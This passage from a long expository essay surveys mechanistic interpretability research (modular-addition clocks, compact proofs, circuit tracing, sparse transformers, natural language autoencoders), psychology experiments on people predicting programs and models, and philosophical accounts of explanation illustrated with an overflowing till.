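Clock 14 hardly distinguishes 45 from 37, because the two sit at neighbouring marks, but on clock 35 they are almost opposite each other.

### Testing the explanation

It is easy to see spurious patterns in 227,000 numbers, so Nanda and colleagues needed evidence that the network really works this way. They first rewrote the weights as combinations of waves. Of 56 possible frequencies, the first set of weights used only six substantially, and later parts of the network used five of those six. The pattern in the weights is visible only in the right notation, as with Zenil and colleagues' number sequences, which looked complicated in decimal but simple in binary. It must have helped that the task was arithmetic, for which mathematicians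 already had that notation.

The researchers then changed the network and measured its error using the loss, which is 0 if the network gives the correct answer a probability of 1 and 4.73 if it gives all 113 answers the same probability.

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10^−7 |
| Replace 433 of the 512 neurons with the formulas the explanation predicts | 2.5 × 10^−7 |
| Keep only the neuron activity that matches the sines and cosines of the five clocks | 1.2 × 10^−7 |
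| Remove that activity and keep the rest | 5.27 |

The third and fourth rows are the most convincing. The network did slightly better with only the parts that the explanation covers, and worse than guessing without them. This would not have happened if the weights merely resembled some waves.

The explanation also showed why the network improved suddenly after 10,000 rounds of training. The researchers measured how well it did with only the five clocks and found that the clocks had been forming since about round 1,400. Before that, the network had stored the answers to its training questions. The sudden improvement came some time after the clocks had formed, when training removed most of what was left of those stored answers.

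Nanda and colleagues can therefore explain why the network answers 37, and say what would happen if somebody removed a clock, without going through its 227,000 weights. Their account is incomplete, since 79 neurons didn't fit the simple formulas well. Producing it took a lot of manual work, and they could not have predicted when the network would suddenly improve.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

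Removing parts of a network tests an explanation of it only on average. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) set a stricter test by using an explanation to prove that a network is right at least a certain percentage of the time.

The researchers trained 151 networks to return the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks were right 99.92 per cent of the time. Each had one attention head and no neurons of the kind described above. The head gives each number a share of attention and copies the numbers to the output in proportion to their shares. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its share relative to the others by about 3.4, while the order of the numbers hardly matters. For the input 12, 50, 7, 48, the number 50 gets about 12 times the attention of 48, or 92 per cent of the total, so the output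 is 50.

The most obvious proof is to have a computer try all 64^4, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. This gives the exact accuracy without using any of the above, but each additional number in the input would multiply the work by at least 64. Gross and colleagues could feasibly do it only for inputs of up to four numbers.

A shorter proof uses the structure of the network. Because the head only mixes the numbers it copies, the researchers could prove that the network is right on an input such as 12, 50, 7, 48 if it is right on certain simpler inputs. These have the same largest number and the same last number but only one other value, such as 12, 50, 12, 48 and 7, 50, 7, 48. The computer then has to check at most 64³ = 262,144 combinations of three numbers, each in a few versions.

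Still shorter proofs consider only two numbers at a time and rely on the rest of the explanation. The researchers wrote 102 proof methods in all, including these:

| Method | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved, average of 151 networks |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check combinations of three numbers | 34 million | At least 95.3% |
| Check pairs, using the whole explanation | 2 million | At least 70.2% |
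| The same, without one trick for combining the parts | 2 million | At least 34.9% |

The second method needs about four million times less work than the first and loses less than five percentage points. Reducing the work by a further factor of 16 loses another 25 points.

The networks are equally accurate in every row. The guarantee weakens because a proof has to allow for the worst case in anything it leaves unchecked. Suppose the correct answer leads by 5 points, and two parts of a network can each reduce that lead by up to 3, but never on the same input, so the lead is always at least 2. A proof that covers the two parts separately has to allow for a lead of 5 − 3 − 3 = −1, so it cannot establish that the network is right.

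The proofs can therefore be used to grade explanations. In some networks, attention depended almost entirely on the size of the numbers, as the explanation predicts, and in others it depended less on size. Proofs of the same length generally gave better guarantees for the networks that fit the explanation more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method because it favours explanations that are both accurate and simple.

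A proof of this kind also differs from the five-state busy beaver proof, which readers can trust without understanding it. Trying every input requires no understanding, but Gross and colleagues could shorten the work only where they knew what a part of the network did. They could do little to shorten the check of the weights that copy numbers to the output.

The main difficulty for Gross and colleagues was leftover noise. Slightly simplifying each of several sets of weights introduced small errors, and the worst possible combination of these errors was orders of magnitude larger than the actual one, which made the guarantee worthless. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many networks, there is no short reason a person could understand for why the errors don't build up this way. If so, a network can be reliable even if nobody can give a brief proof that it is. This difficulty arose with one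 attention head and a task that takes one line to state, whereas language models have many layers.

### Why large models are harder to read

A language model is hard to understand neuron by neuron because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*). The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a model has more concepts to represent than neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons and uses each neuron for many concepts.

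Two neurons can represent three concepts as the activations (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which point in directions 120 degrees apart. If only one concept is present at a time, the two activations together identify it. The first activation alone may not, because −0.5 could mean either the second or the third concept.

*Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) reviews researchers' progress in understanding these networks. In one project, OpenAI researchers used the language model GPT-4 to describe what each neuron in the older GPT-2 responds to. The descriptions matched the real activity well, with a correlation of at least 0.8, for more than 1,000 neurons, but not for the vast majority.

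Researchers can also look for information spread across many neurons. Chalmers recounts an experiment in which researchers worked out from the activations of a network trained to play the board game Othello which squares held black or white pieces. When they changed the activations for one square from black to white, the network made moves that suited the changed board. This is good evidence that the network uses the information rather than merely containing it.

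Other interventions have had less consistent effects. Researchers altered one layer of a language model so that it generated text placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome, including advice to fly there to see it. But the altered model did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower".

Keller and Eisenmann apply Marr's three levels to language models. People understand the hardware, wrote the program that multiplies the matrices, and chose the goal of training, which at first is to predict the next token. This doesn't cover all three levels, because the program that multiplies the matrices is the same whatever the weights are. It is closer to the wiring of the 6502 than to Donkey Kong, and understanding it is not enough to know what steps a particular model follows to find the capital of a state.

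### Tracing one answer through a model

In 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a method for finding such steps. *Circuit Tracing* describes how the company's researchers build a replacement model by substituting a more readable component for the layers of neurons. They train this component to imitate the original layers using features, which are patterns of activity that ideally correspond to one concept each. For a given prompt, they then draw a graph of which features contributed to which others and to the answer.

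*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes the best-known example. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. In the graph, a feature for Texas became active before the answer, Austin. They then suppressed that feature in the original model and put one for California in its place, and the model answered Sacramento. If the model had only stored a link between Dallas and Austin, swapping the state should not have had this effect.

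The graphs leave a lot out. They contain "error nodes", which stand for whatever the replacement failed to reproduce. The PyPI description of *circuit-tracer*, an open-source version of the method, lists these alongside the features. The original method also took the attention pattern as given. A graph could show that information moved from one word to another, but not why the model had attended to that word. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to cover this a few months later.

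Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a third-party summary of the work, reports that only about 25 per cent of prompts yield satisfying insight. This figure is a judgement by the people who drew the graphs, so it isn't comparable with the percentages that Gross and colleagues proved. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) also says that the graphs "(partially) reveal" a model's steps.

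Šekrst and Geld also point out that the graph describes the replacement model, and explains the original only if the two work in the same way. Matching outputs don't guarantee this. For example, a table of 131,072 sums could replace the 6502's adder without carrying anything from one bit to the next. The Dallas test reduces this worry because the original model answered "Sacramento", but it doesn't remove the worry because the features the researchers swapped came from the replacement.

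### Models with few connections

Another approach is to train models that are easier to read from the start. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small models on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron with few connections can't easily distribute its computation across many others.

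The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, an algorithm removed as many parts of the model as it could while keeping the error low. It fixed each removed part at its average activation, so the part could no longer respond to the input. The remaining parts are the circuit for the task. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

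One task is to close a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit that does this has 12 parts and nine connections. Near the start of the model, one neuron becomes active at any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark. The model could still do the task when the researchers removed everything except the circuit, but did it badly when they removed only the circuit.

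They could also use a circuit to predict a mistake. In Python, a list ends with one square bracket, and a list inside another list needs two. One model estimates the depth by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far, then checking whether the average is high enough. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that it must be at least 0.2:

| Code so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Closing brackets given |
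|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short simple list | 1 | 8 | 0.125 | One, correctly |
| Short list inside another | 2 | 8 | 0.25 | Two, correctly |
| Long list inside another | 2 | 20 | 0.1 | One, wrongly |

The researchers predicted from the circuit that long lists would mislead the model, and they were right. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. The circuit was informative about cases outside the task the researchers had used to find it, as a good explanation should be.

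*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, and that this is not true of an ordinary model.

Gao and colleagues studied three circuits by hand, which they chose because they looked simple, and each took about a day of a researcher's time. Sparse models are very inefficient to train and run, and the team thinks they are unlikely ever to match the best models. Keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights is still difficult. To explain an existing model, the team trained a sparse one alongside it, with translators between their activations. Those results are preliminary, and the explanation again depends on studying a substitute, in this case the sparse model.

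### Descriptions in ordinary English

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, introduced in 2026, produce text instead of graphs. As Šekrst and Geld describe them, one copy of a language model receives the activations from a single point in the original and writes a few short phrases about them. A second copy reads only the phrases and tries to reconstruct the activations. Training rewards both copies for a close match. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one no better than always giving the average activations scores 0. For three Claude models, scores were between about 0.6 and 0.8.

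Šekrst and Geld object that this score measures whether a description identifies the activations, not whether it explains what they do. Their example description contains two claims: that the state occurs with words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the first claim is enough to reconstruct the activations, deleting the second does not change the score. Replacing the second with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would lower the score only if the new words led the second copy to different activations. Similarly, "the Lone Star State" and "the state where Dallas is" both identify Texas, but only the latter gives any information about how the model gets from Dallas to Austin.

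Anthropic's own measurements fit this criticism. Its researchers deleted claims about the input text from the descriptions. The reconstruction worsened most when they deleted true claims, less when they deleted false but related ones, and least when they deleted unrelated ones. A false claim can therefore help if it is close enough to the truth. The rate of invented details did not fall during training.

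The method has still led to discoveries that other evidence confirmed. The descriptions suggested that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 was treating an English-speaking user as Russian. The researchers then found translated prompts with untranslated answers in the training data. In another case, the descriptions indicated that a model writing a couplet would end it with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the descriptions, reconstructed the activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's original activations. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time.

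Anthropic recommends treating the descriptions as hypotheses and checking them by other means. Šekrst and Geld reply that there are no other means in the cases where people most want the tool, such as finding out whether a model has a hidden aim. This is a serious problem, but they overstate it by calling the safeguard unavailable, since they themselves propose changing the part of a description that says what a state does and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly. That wouldn't prove that the model has a particular aim, but it could rule out some false descriptions.

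Such checks have to be detailed because, as Chalmers points out, someone who knows only that a model's features for "kill" and "humans" are active can't tell whether the model represents "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Even a complete proposition could be a goal, a belief or a mere supposition.

### Whether there is a compact account to find

Keller and Eisenmann conclude that current methods usually explain only a narrow subset of a model's abilities, prompts or neurons. People disagree about whether this will change.

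In 2024 Wolfram argued that training finds processes that work but are computationally irreducible, so nobody should expect a short explanation of them. This is worth taking seriously because training rewards a network for correct outputs and gives no extra reward for a process that people can follow. The leftover noise in Gross and colleagues' networks, for example, may have no short explanation.

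However, the claim does not hold for all trained networks, because the five clocks are a compact account of a network with 227,000 weights. It may still be true of most of what large models do, since researchers have mainly succeeded with tasks they chose for their simplicity. Circuit tracing fails to explain many prompts, but this doesn't settle the matter either, because the tools could be inadequate.

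Irreducibility also doesn't quite fit these networks. Zwirn and Delahaye defined it by how the work of prediction grows with the number of steps, but a transformer of fixed size uses the same number of layers for every token. A machine can also lack a shortcut and still have a compact account. Antihydra, for example, has a very compact account, but nobody can predict whether it stops. Wolfram's view of trained networks therefore needs evidence separate from the evidence on cellular automata.

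Konrad Kording, who also worked on the 6502 experiments, and Timothy Lillicrap suggested in 2019 that people may be able to understand a network's learning rule and goal, but not the finished network. For the addition network, the rule and goal fit in one sentence: adjust the weights to reduce the errors on 30 per cent of the questions, and keep the weights small. This partly explains the network's behaviour, since Nanda and colleagues found that without the pressure to keep weights small, or something similar, it never learned to answer questions outside its training set.

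But nobody could have predicted the five clocks from that sentence. Keller and Eisenmann argue more generally that researchers fail to predict many of a model's abilities from its goal, training data and design. They compare training with evolution, in which the simple goals of surviving and reproducing led to behaviour as complicated as defending a territory. Someone who knows the circuit in Gao and colleagues' model knows that a long list makes it leave out a bracket, which someone who knows only the model's goal, training data and design would not.

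Barez and colleagues distinguish an "ambitious" approach, which seeks complete understanding of a network's mechanisms, from a "pragmatic" one, which seeks partial knowledge useful for particular safety tasks. Gao and colleagues take the ambitious approach and hope to explain models fully, down to single connections. Chalmers also expects progress, although he notes that the halting problem may limit what any general method can discover. Sparse models offer a fairly direct test of Wolfram's view. If researchers could make them much larger and still explain their circuits, that would count against his view, but an ordinary model of the same ability might still work in a way that nobody can summarise.

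## Studies of people predicting programs and models

Gao and colleagues needed about a day to work out each circuit in their sparse models by hand, although they could see every weight. Psychologists and computing teachers have tested people on much easier machines, such as twenty-line programs and formulas with two inputs. In several of these experiments, participants could see the whole rule and the starting state and only had to predict the result.

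### Students tracing short programs

Lister, Adams and colleagues (2004), in *A Multi-National Study of Reading and Tracing Skills in Novice Programmers*, tested 941 students from seven countries, most of them at or near the end of their first semester of programming. The test had twelve multiple-choice questions with four options each. In some questions, students had to pick the result of a complete piece of code, and in the others, the line that would complete an unfinished piece.

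Question 2 is of the first kind. Its program uses two lists of numbers, 1, 2, 4, 7 and 1, 2, 5, 7. Programmers usually number the positions in a list from 0, so the 7 is at position 3 in both lists. The program starts there in both lists, with a count of 0. As long as both positions are greater than 0, it compares the numbers at those positions. If they are equal, it adds 1 to the count and moves back one place in both lists. Otherwise it moves back one place in the list with the larger number.

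| Round | First list | Second list | Move | Count afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 (position 3) | 7 (position 3) | Back in both lists | 1 |
| 2 | 4 (position 2) | 5 (position 2) | Back in the second | 1 |
| 3 | 4 (position 2) | 2 (position 1) | Back in the first | 1 |
| 4 | 2 (position 1) | 2 (position 1) | Back in both lists | 2 |

Both positions are now 0, so the program stops with a count of 2. The lists have three numbers in common, but the program never compares the two 1s at position 0.

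Of the 644 students who had this question, 65 per cent chose the right answer, and pure guessing would have given 25 per cent. Results varied greatly among the 556 students who had all twelve questions, more than half of whom came from a single institution:

| Total score out of 12 | Students | Correct on Question 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 12 | 152 | 87% |
| 8 or 9 | 135 | 76% |
| 5 to 7 | 142 | 56% |
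| 0 to 4 | 127 | 28% |

On average, these students answered 60 per cent of the questions correctly. Lister and colleagues point out that students with middling scores must have understood loops and lists, since they got some of the questions right. These students lacked the ability to work reliably through a long chain of steps, or to reason about the code more abstractly.

The researchers also asked 37 students to think aloud or to recall how they had found their answers. Eight students from the top group gave usable interviews about Question 2. All eight went through the code step by step and got the right answer, and none remarked along the way that the program counts matching numbers. A student from the second group did notice that it "pretty much counts similar digits in the arrays", but wrongly answered 3. He roughly understood the program's purpose but missed the detail that decided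 the result. Nobody asked the eight top-group students about the purpose, so they may have understood it too, but they didn't need to understand it to answer correctly.

Lister and colleagues then looked at what 56 of the students had written on their papers:

| Notes on the page | Answers | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 256 | 50% |
| The values of a variable as it changed | 215 | 75% |
| A table of several variables, updated at every change | 73 | 77% |

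Students chose whether to take notes, so the notes may not have caused the better results. Someone who is guessing has no reason to take notes. Students also wrote less on at least one of the harder questions. Only a fifth left the page blank for Question 2, but 55 per cent did for Question 8, which about half of all students got wrong. The difference of 25 points or more therefore probably exaggerates the benefit of notes.

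### How many values a person can hold

A person tracing a program without notes has to keep its state in working memory, which holds information briefly while the person uses it. Crichton, Agrawala and Hanrahan (2021), in *The Role of Working Memory in Program Tracing*, measured how much of a program's state fits there. They recruited people online who had passed a short test of tracing Python programs, and told them not to use paper.

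In the first experiment, 15 people saw ten lines such as "x = 4" for two seconds each and then had to give the value of every variable. They remembered 6.5 values on average when the names were letters and 7.2 when they were common nouns, a difference that could be due to chance. Scores varied much more between individuals, and five people averaged nine or better with both kinds of name.

The second experiment added arithmetic. Fourteen people went through eleven-line programs one line at a time and could not look back. Nearly every line defined a new variable by adding or subtracting earlier ones. Each attempt ended at the first mistake, which came at line 7.9 on average, counting an attempt without mistakes as 12.

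Crichton and colleagues sorted the 101 mistakes by likely cause. For example, if x is 7, t is 6 and b is 13, someone who answers 1 for x − b, instead of −6, has probably used t in place of b. A mix-up of this kind could explain 53 of the mistakes, and the researchers counted the other 48 as errors of calculation. The mix-ups typically came at line 7 of the program, and the errors of calculation at line 3 or 4. This fits the idea that memory fails as it fills up, but the method of sorting may have contributed to the difference. A person who holds two variables can confuse them in only two ways, while one who holds seven can get up to twelve different wrong answers by confusing them. A slip in arithmetic is therefore more likely to look like a mix-up towards the end of a program.

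In a third experiment, participants could reread any line, but the screen blurred every line except the one under the mouse pointer. In 55 per cent of attempts they began with the last line and worked back to the values it needed, and in the rest they began at the top. Working backwards led them to return to each line 1.37 more times on average. Crichton and colleagues treat these returns as signs of forgetting, though some people may have found it easier to look again than to memorise.

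A limit of about seven values is severe even for old machines such as the 6502. A program on that chip depends on thousands of bytes of memory as well as the seven bytes in the chip's registers. A person might just keep track of the registers, though the experiment used single digits and a byte can be as large as 255.

### What experience changes

Experienced programmers can often avoid tracing. Lister and colleagues describe research on schemas, standard solutions that a programmer recognises and can think about as a unit, such as a loop that adds up a list. Experts understand and memorise code faster when it follows a schema. Crichton and colleagues report that experts fall back on tracing when they don't recognise the structure. In a study by Beth Adelson, experts did better than novices on typical tasks with well-written code, but novices sometimes did better on unnatural tasks.

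A schema is therefore a coarse description like those the designers of the 6502 built into the chip, and it works only for programs that fit it. Question 2 nearly fits the schema for counting matches, but skips position 0. The student who answered 3 read the code the way teachers want students to learn to read it, but got the wrong answer because he didn't check the ends of the lists.

Lister and colleagues cite research by Davies, who found that experts make extensive use of written records when they write programs, while novices try to keep the information in their heads.

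### Thinking that one understands a device

People may also be wrong about how much they understand. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published twelve studies of what they called the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure:

1. The participants learned to rate their understanding on a scale of seven points, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
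2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a zip or a can opener.
3. They wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, with each step causing the next.
4. They answered a question that required knowing how the thing works, and then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again.

People rated their understanding lower after trying to explain it. They overrated their knowledge of devices more than their knowledge of facts (such as the names of capital cities), film plots or procedures (such as cooking pasta). *Knowing the limits of one's understanding* (Mills and Keil, 2004) extended the work to children, and other researchers have found that experts also overrate their understanding. *It doesn’t matter if you are in charge of the trees* (Körner, Schütz and Petersen, 2024) found the same effect for devices in three studies with 607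 people.

People may be answering an easier question than the researchers meant. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that they confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. For example, someone who asks how a wireless speaker works usually wants to know how to connect a phone to it, not how short-range radio waves carry the music.

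Rozenblit and Keil found that the illusion of explanatory depth was strongest for devices with visible mechanisms. A person looking at a zip can work out part of the explanation on the spot, and may mistake this for something they already knew. If that is the reason, the illusion could be weaker for computers, because people can't watch their parts move.

Meyers et al. (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that explaining one thing also lowers people's ratings of their understanding of unrelated things. Part of the drop may therefore come from a general loss of confidence rather than from finding a particular gap, which is the usual interpretation. In either case, the ratings measure what people think of their own understanding. These studies give a reason to distrust anyone's feeling of having grasped a machine, but someone who overrates their knowledge of zips can still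 learn how a zip works.

### Seeing the formula behind a price

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested people's grasp of a machine more directly, by asking them to predict its output. The four experiments had 3,800 participants, all recruited online. The machine was a formula that estimates the price of a New York apartment by multiplying each input by a fixed number and adding up the results. For instance, each bathroom adds $350,000.

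One version of the formula used two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area. The other used eight, including the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment, but some participants also saw the formula, while others saw only the prices it predicted. The two versions gave the same prices, rounded to the nearest $100,000, for all but one unusual apartment, so the groups differed only in what they could see of the formula.

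In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments. A control group had no formula. For each of twelve more apartments, everyone else guessed what the formula would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

People who saw the formula with two inputs guessed its predictions best, as the researchers had expected. People who saw the formula with eight inputs guessed worst, even worse than people who saw no formula. The researchers had not planned this comparison, but they found the same result in a second experiment with 750 people and lower prices. Anyone who saw the eight-input formula could have worked out its predictions exactly with a calculator, because every number they needed was on the screen. Without a calculator, seeing the full formula seems to have made them worse at predicting its output.

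Seeing the formula also didn't help people catch its mistakes. The last apartment, which the researchers had invented, had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula didn't account for this odd combination and predicted a price that was much too high. People who could see the formula gave estimates closer to this prediction than people who couldn't. On ordinary apartments, the formula was usually more accurate than the participants, but those who saw the simple formula followed it no more closely than those who saw only the predictions of the version with eight inputs.

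Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula distracted people from the apartments. In the third experiment, participants estimated the prices themselves before they learned about the formula, and those who then saw it corrected its mistakes better than those who saw it in the first two experiments. In the fourth, some participants saw a note pointing out that an apartment was unusual, and among them the disadvantage of seeing the formula practically disappeared. This is fairly strong evidence of distraction, because the researchers changed only what people noticed, not what they knew about the formula.

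### Explanations of a neural network

Nobody can use a neural network's weights the way those participants could have used the formula's eight numbers. Hase and Bansal (2020) therefore tested, in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, whether automatically generated explanations help people predict a network's outputs. One network classified excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative, and another used personal data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The participants were 32 students who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics.

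The students first studied 16 examples with the network's outputs, then predicted its outputs for test cases. These were either new cases or altered versions of cases whose outputs the students already knew. The students then saw the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the same test cases again. The network was right on half of the test cases, so a student who always gave the true answer would have matched its output only half the time.

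Before they saw any explanations, the students were right 63 per cent of the time on reviews and 71 per cent on incomes, or, with the same answers grouped differently, 70 per cent on new cases and 63 per cent on altered ones. With only two possible outputs, guessing would have given 50 per cent. The explanations changed these figures by the following numbers of percentage points:

| Explanation | Reviews | Incomes | New cases | Altered cases |
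|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much each of the main inputs counted (LIME) | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| A rule that nearly always leads to the same output (Anchor) | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| The most similar typical example (Prototype) | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| A few changes that would reverse the output (Decision Boundary) | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| All of these together (Composite) | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

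Only the gains of 11.3 and 9.5 points were statistically significant, by a test that a useless explanation would pass about one time in 20. Since the table has 20 entries, one significant result would be unsurprising even if none of the explanations helped. Practice may also have contributed to the gains, because the students always saw the explanations in the second round. But most of the figures have a margin of error of about ±10 points, so the experiment could easily have missed moderate benefits.

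The students also rated the explanations, but their ratings did not predict how much an explanation helped them with altered cases. They rated the combined explanations among the best, although these did not clearly improve their predictions. The students were poor judges of whether they had understood, as people were with zips and can openers.

### Language models in place of participants

Both the systems that researchers want to explain and the predictors have changed since then. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) reviews tests in which the explanations come from language models, which can describe their own reasoning in words. It cites Limpijankit and colleagues (2025), who applied the test with altered cases to models that write whole texts and found that explanations help more with tasks that require a skill than with tasks that require knowledge. This may be because a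 model's description of a method also applies to the next case, while an account of how it came to know one fact is little help in guessing which other facts it knows.

In automated tests, another language model makes the predictions, so researchers don't have to recruit people. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* warns that the predicting model can predict correctly without using the explanations. For example, if it has to predict how another model will answer a question about the capital of Texas, it can answer "Austin" from its own knowledge. Hase and Bansal prevented people from succeeding this way by including equal numbers of right and wrong outputs. That may not be enough with language models, because two models trained on similar text may also make similar mistakes. A high score in an automated test is therefore weak evidence that a person could make the same predictions.

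### Tools and teams

The experiments with human participants tested individuals, mostly without tools, on tasks that took minutes or at most a couple of hours. The limit of seven values applies to people who cannot write the values down. A debugger that lists the current value of every variable removes that limit. Crichton and colleagues recommend such tools but did not test any.

The notes about unusual apartments come closest to a controlled test of an aid, because Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues decided who saw them, whereas Lister's students chose whether to write anything down. The notes drew attention to what mattered but did none of the calculation.

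None of the experiments measured what people can understand together. In *The Feasibility of Folk Science* (2010), Keil argues that most people's explanations of how the world works are coarse and full of gaps, and that scientists' may not be very different. He thinks science succeeds anyway because scientists learn to use one another's understanding. The volunteers who settled the fifth busy beaver value combined their work in this way.

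## Philosophical arguments about explanation and understanding

The eight top students who traced Question 2 aloud for Lister and colleagues got the right answer, but none of them mentioned what the program was for. Experiments can't settle whether they understood the program, because that depends on what understanding is. Philosophers of science have argued about this since the 1940s, usually with physics in mind. Their arguments also bear on whether a complete record of a computer's steps explains what it did.

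Suppose a shop's till runs a small program on an old processor like the 6502. A customer buys three things that cost 120, 90 and 75 pence. The total should be 285, but the till prints 29. A record of the run looks like this:

| Step | Price added | Total in memory |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0 |
| 1 | 120 | 120 |
| 2 | 90 | 210 |
| 3 | 75 | 29 |

The program keeps the total in a single byte, which can't hold a number above 255. In binary, 285 is 100011101. The last eight digits, worth 29, go into the byte, and the first, worth 256, goes into the carry digit, which the program ignores. A complete record would also list the state of every wire and transistor at every tick of the clock.

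### Deduction from laws

The philosophers Hempel and Oppenheim argue in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948) that to explain an event is to deduce it from general laws and particular conditions. One of their examples is a thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury drops briefly and then rises. The glass warms and expands first, which leaves more room for the mercury, and then the mercury warms and expands more than the glass did. The laws of expansion and heat conduction, together with the facts about this thermometer, imply that the mercury will drop and then rise.

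Hempel and Oppenheim set four conditions for a sound explanation, and the record of the till can meet all of them:

| Condition | The record of the till |
|---|---|
| The event follows logically from the explanation | The starting contents of memory and the processor's rule lead to 29 |
| The deduction needs at least one general law | It needs the processor's rule |
| Observation or experiment can test the explanation | Anyone can run the program again |
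| Every statement in it is true | Nobody miscopied a digit, and the hardware worked |

The record qualifies only if it includes the processor's rule. A bare list of states would fail the second condition, because no general rule would connect the 210 with the 29 that follows it. The processor's rule holds only for working chips of one design, so a critic could object that it isn't a law of nature. But an engineer could deduce it from the wiring and the laws of electricity, and Hempel and Oppenheim hold that deducing a narrower rule from more general laws explains it.

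They also held that explanation and prediction have the same logical form, and differ only in whether someone makes the deduction before or after the event. An explanation isn't fully adequate unless it could have served as a prediction. By this standard, someone who simulated the till in advance would have both predicted and explained the 29.

A programmer would probably just say that the total went over 255. This is incomplete in the same way as one of Hempel and Oppenheim's examples, a car that overturned "because" a tyre burst at high speed. Nobody could have predicted the accident from that alone. The programmer can complete her explanation by adding that the prices come to 285 and that the byte drops 256 from any total between 256 and 511. Her deduction then takes two lines and meets all four conditions. The record, with its thousands of voltages, meets them too, so the conditions give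 no reason to prefer either, although most people would feel that only the short one explains why the till printed 29.

The conditions also admit deductions that run from effect to cause. Someone who knows the prices and the printed total can work backwards through the additions. Taking 75 from 29 gives −46, which is 210 in a byte that wraps round at 256. Taking away 90 leaves 120, and taking away 120 leaves 0. The printed 29 therefore implies, by the same rule, that the total started at 0. But the total started at 0 because the program had cleared the byte, not because the till later printed 29. Philosophers usually make this objection with a flagpole, whose height one can deduce from the length of its shadow, though the shadow doesn't explain the height.

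### Seeing consequences without calculating

de Regt and Dieks (2003), in *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding*, shifted attention from the form of an explanation to what scientists can do with a theory. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, a review of de Regt's later book of that name, gives the criterion in its exact wording. A theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its "qualitatively characteristic consequences" without performing exact calculations. De Regt adds that people understand a phenomenon scientifically if they can explain it with an intelligible theory, and if the explanation is consistent and fits the evidence.

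If a gas in a closed container consists of moving molecules, and heating it makes them move faster, they will hit the walls harder and more often, so the pressure will rise. Anyone can see this without calculating individual collisions.

Someone who knows that the till keeps its total in one byte can likewise predict that totals for cheap baskets will be correct, totals for expensive ones will be too low, no total will exceed 255, and adding an item can make the bill smaller. A clerk who has copied out every voltage of one run cannot see any of this without first finding the pattern.

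The Victorian physicist Lord Kelvin proposed a different test of understanding, which was whether one can make a mechanical model of the thing. The test suited nineteenth-century physics, but it is much too easy to pass when the thing is a computer, since a technician can copy the till from its drawings without knowing why it prints 29.

The criterion depends on a person's skills, as de Regt and Dieks intended. Someone who knows binary finds it obvious that a byte drops 256, while the shopkeeper finds the number arbitrary. This dependence seems acceptable for a theory of understanding, since people differ in what they understand.

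A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raises a more serious problem: a made-up story can also be intelligible, consistent and in line with the evidence. Suppose the shopkeeper believes that the till gives a discount of 256 pence on any basket that costs 256 pence or more. This is easy to reason with, and it gives the right answer for every basket below 512 pence. But the program contains no discount. If a programmer gives the total a second byte, the till prints 285 for a 285-pence basket instead of 29, whereas a real discount would still apply. An explanation therefore has to be right about the cause if people want to use it to predict what would happen after a repair.

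Philosophers disagree about whether understanding means knowing a correct explanation or being able to use one. The shopkeeper can use his explanation, but it is false. Someone who has memorised the sentence "the byte overflowed" without knowing what a byte is has a correct explanation but can't use it. Neither could say what the till would print with a second byte, so understanding appears to require both a correct explanation and the ability to use it.

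### One wrong total in a large program

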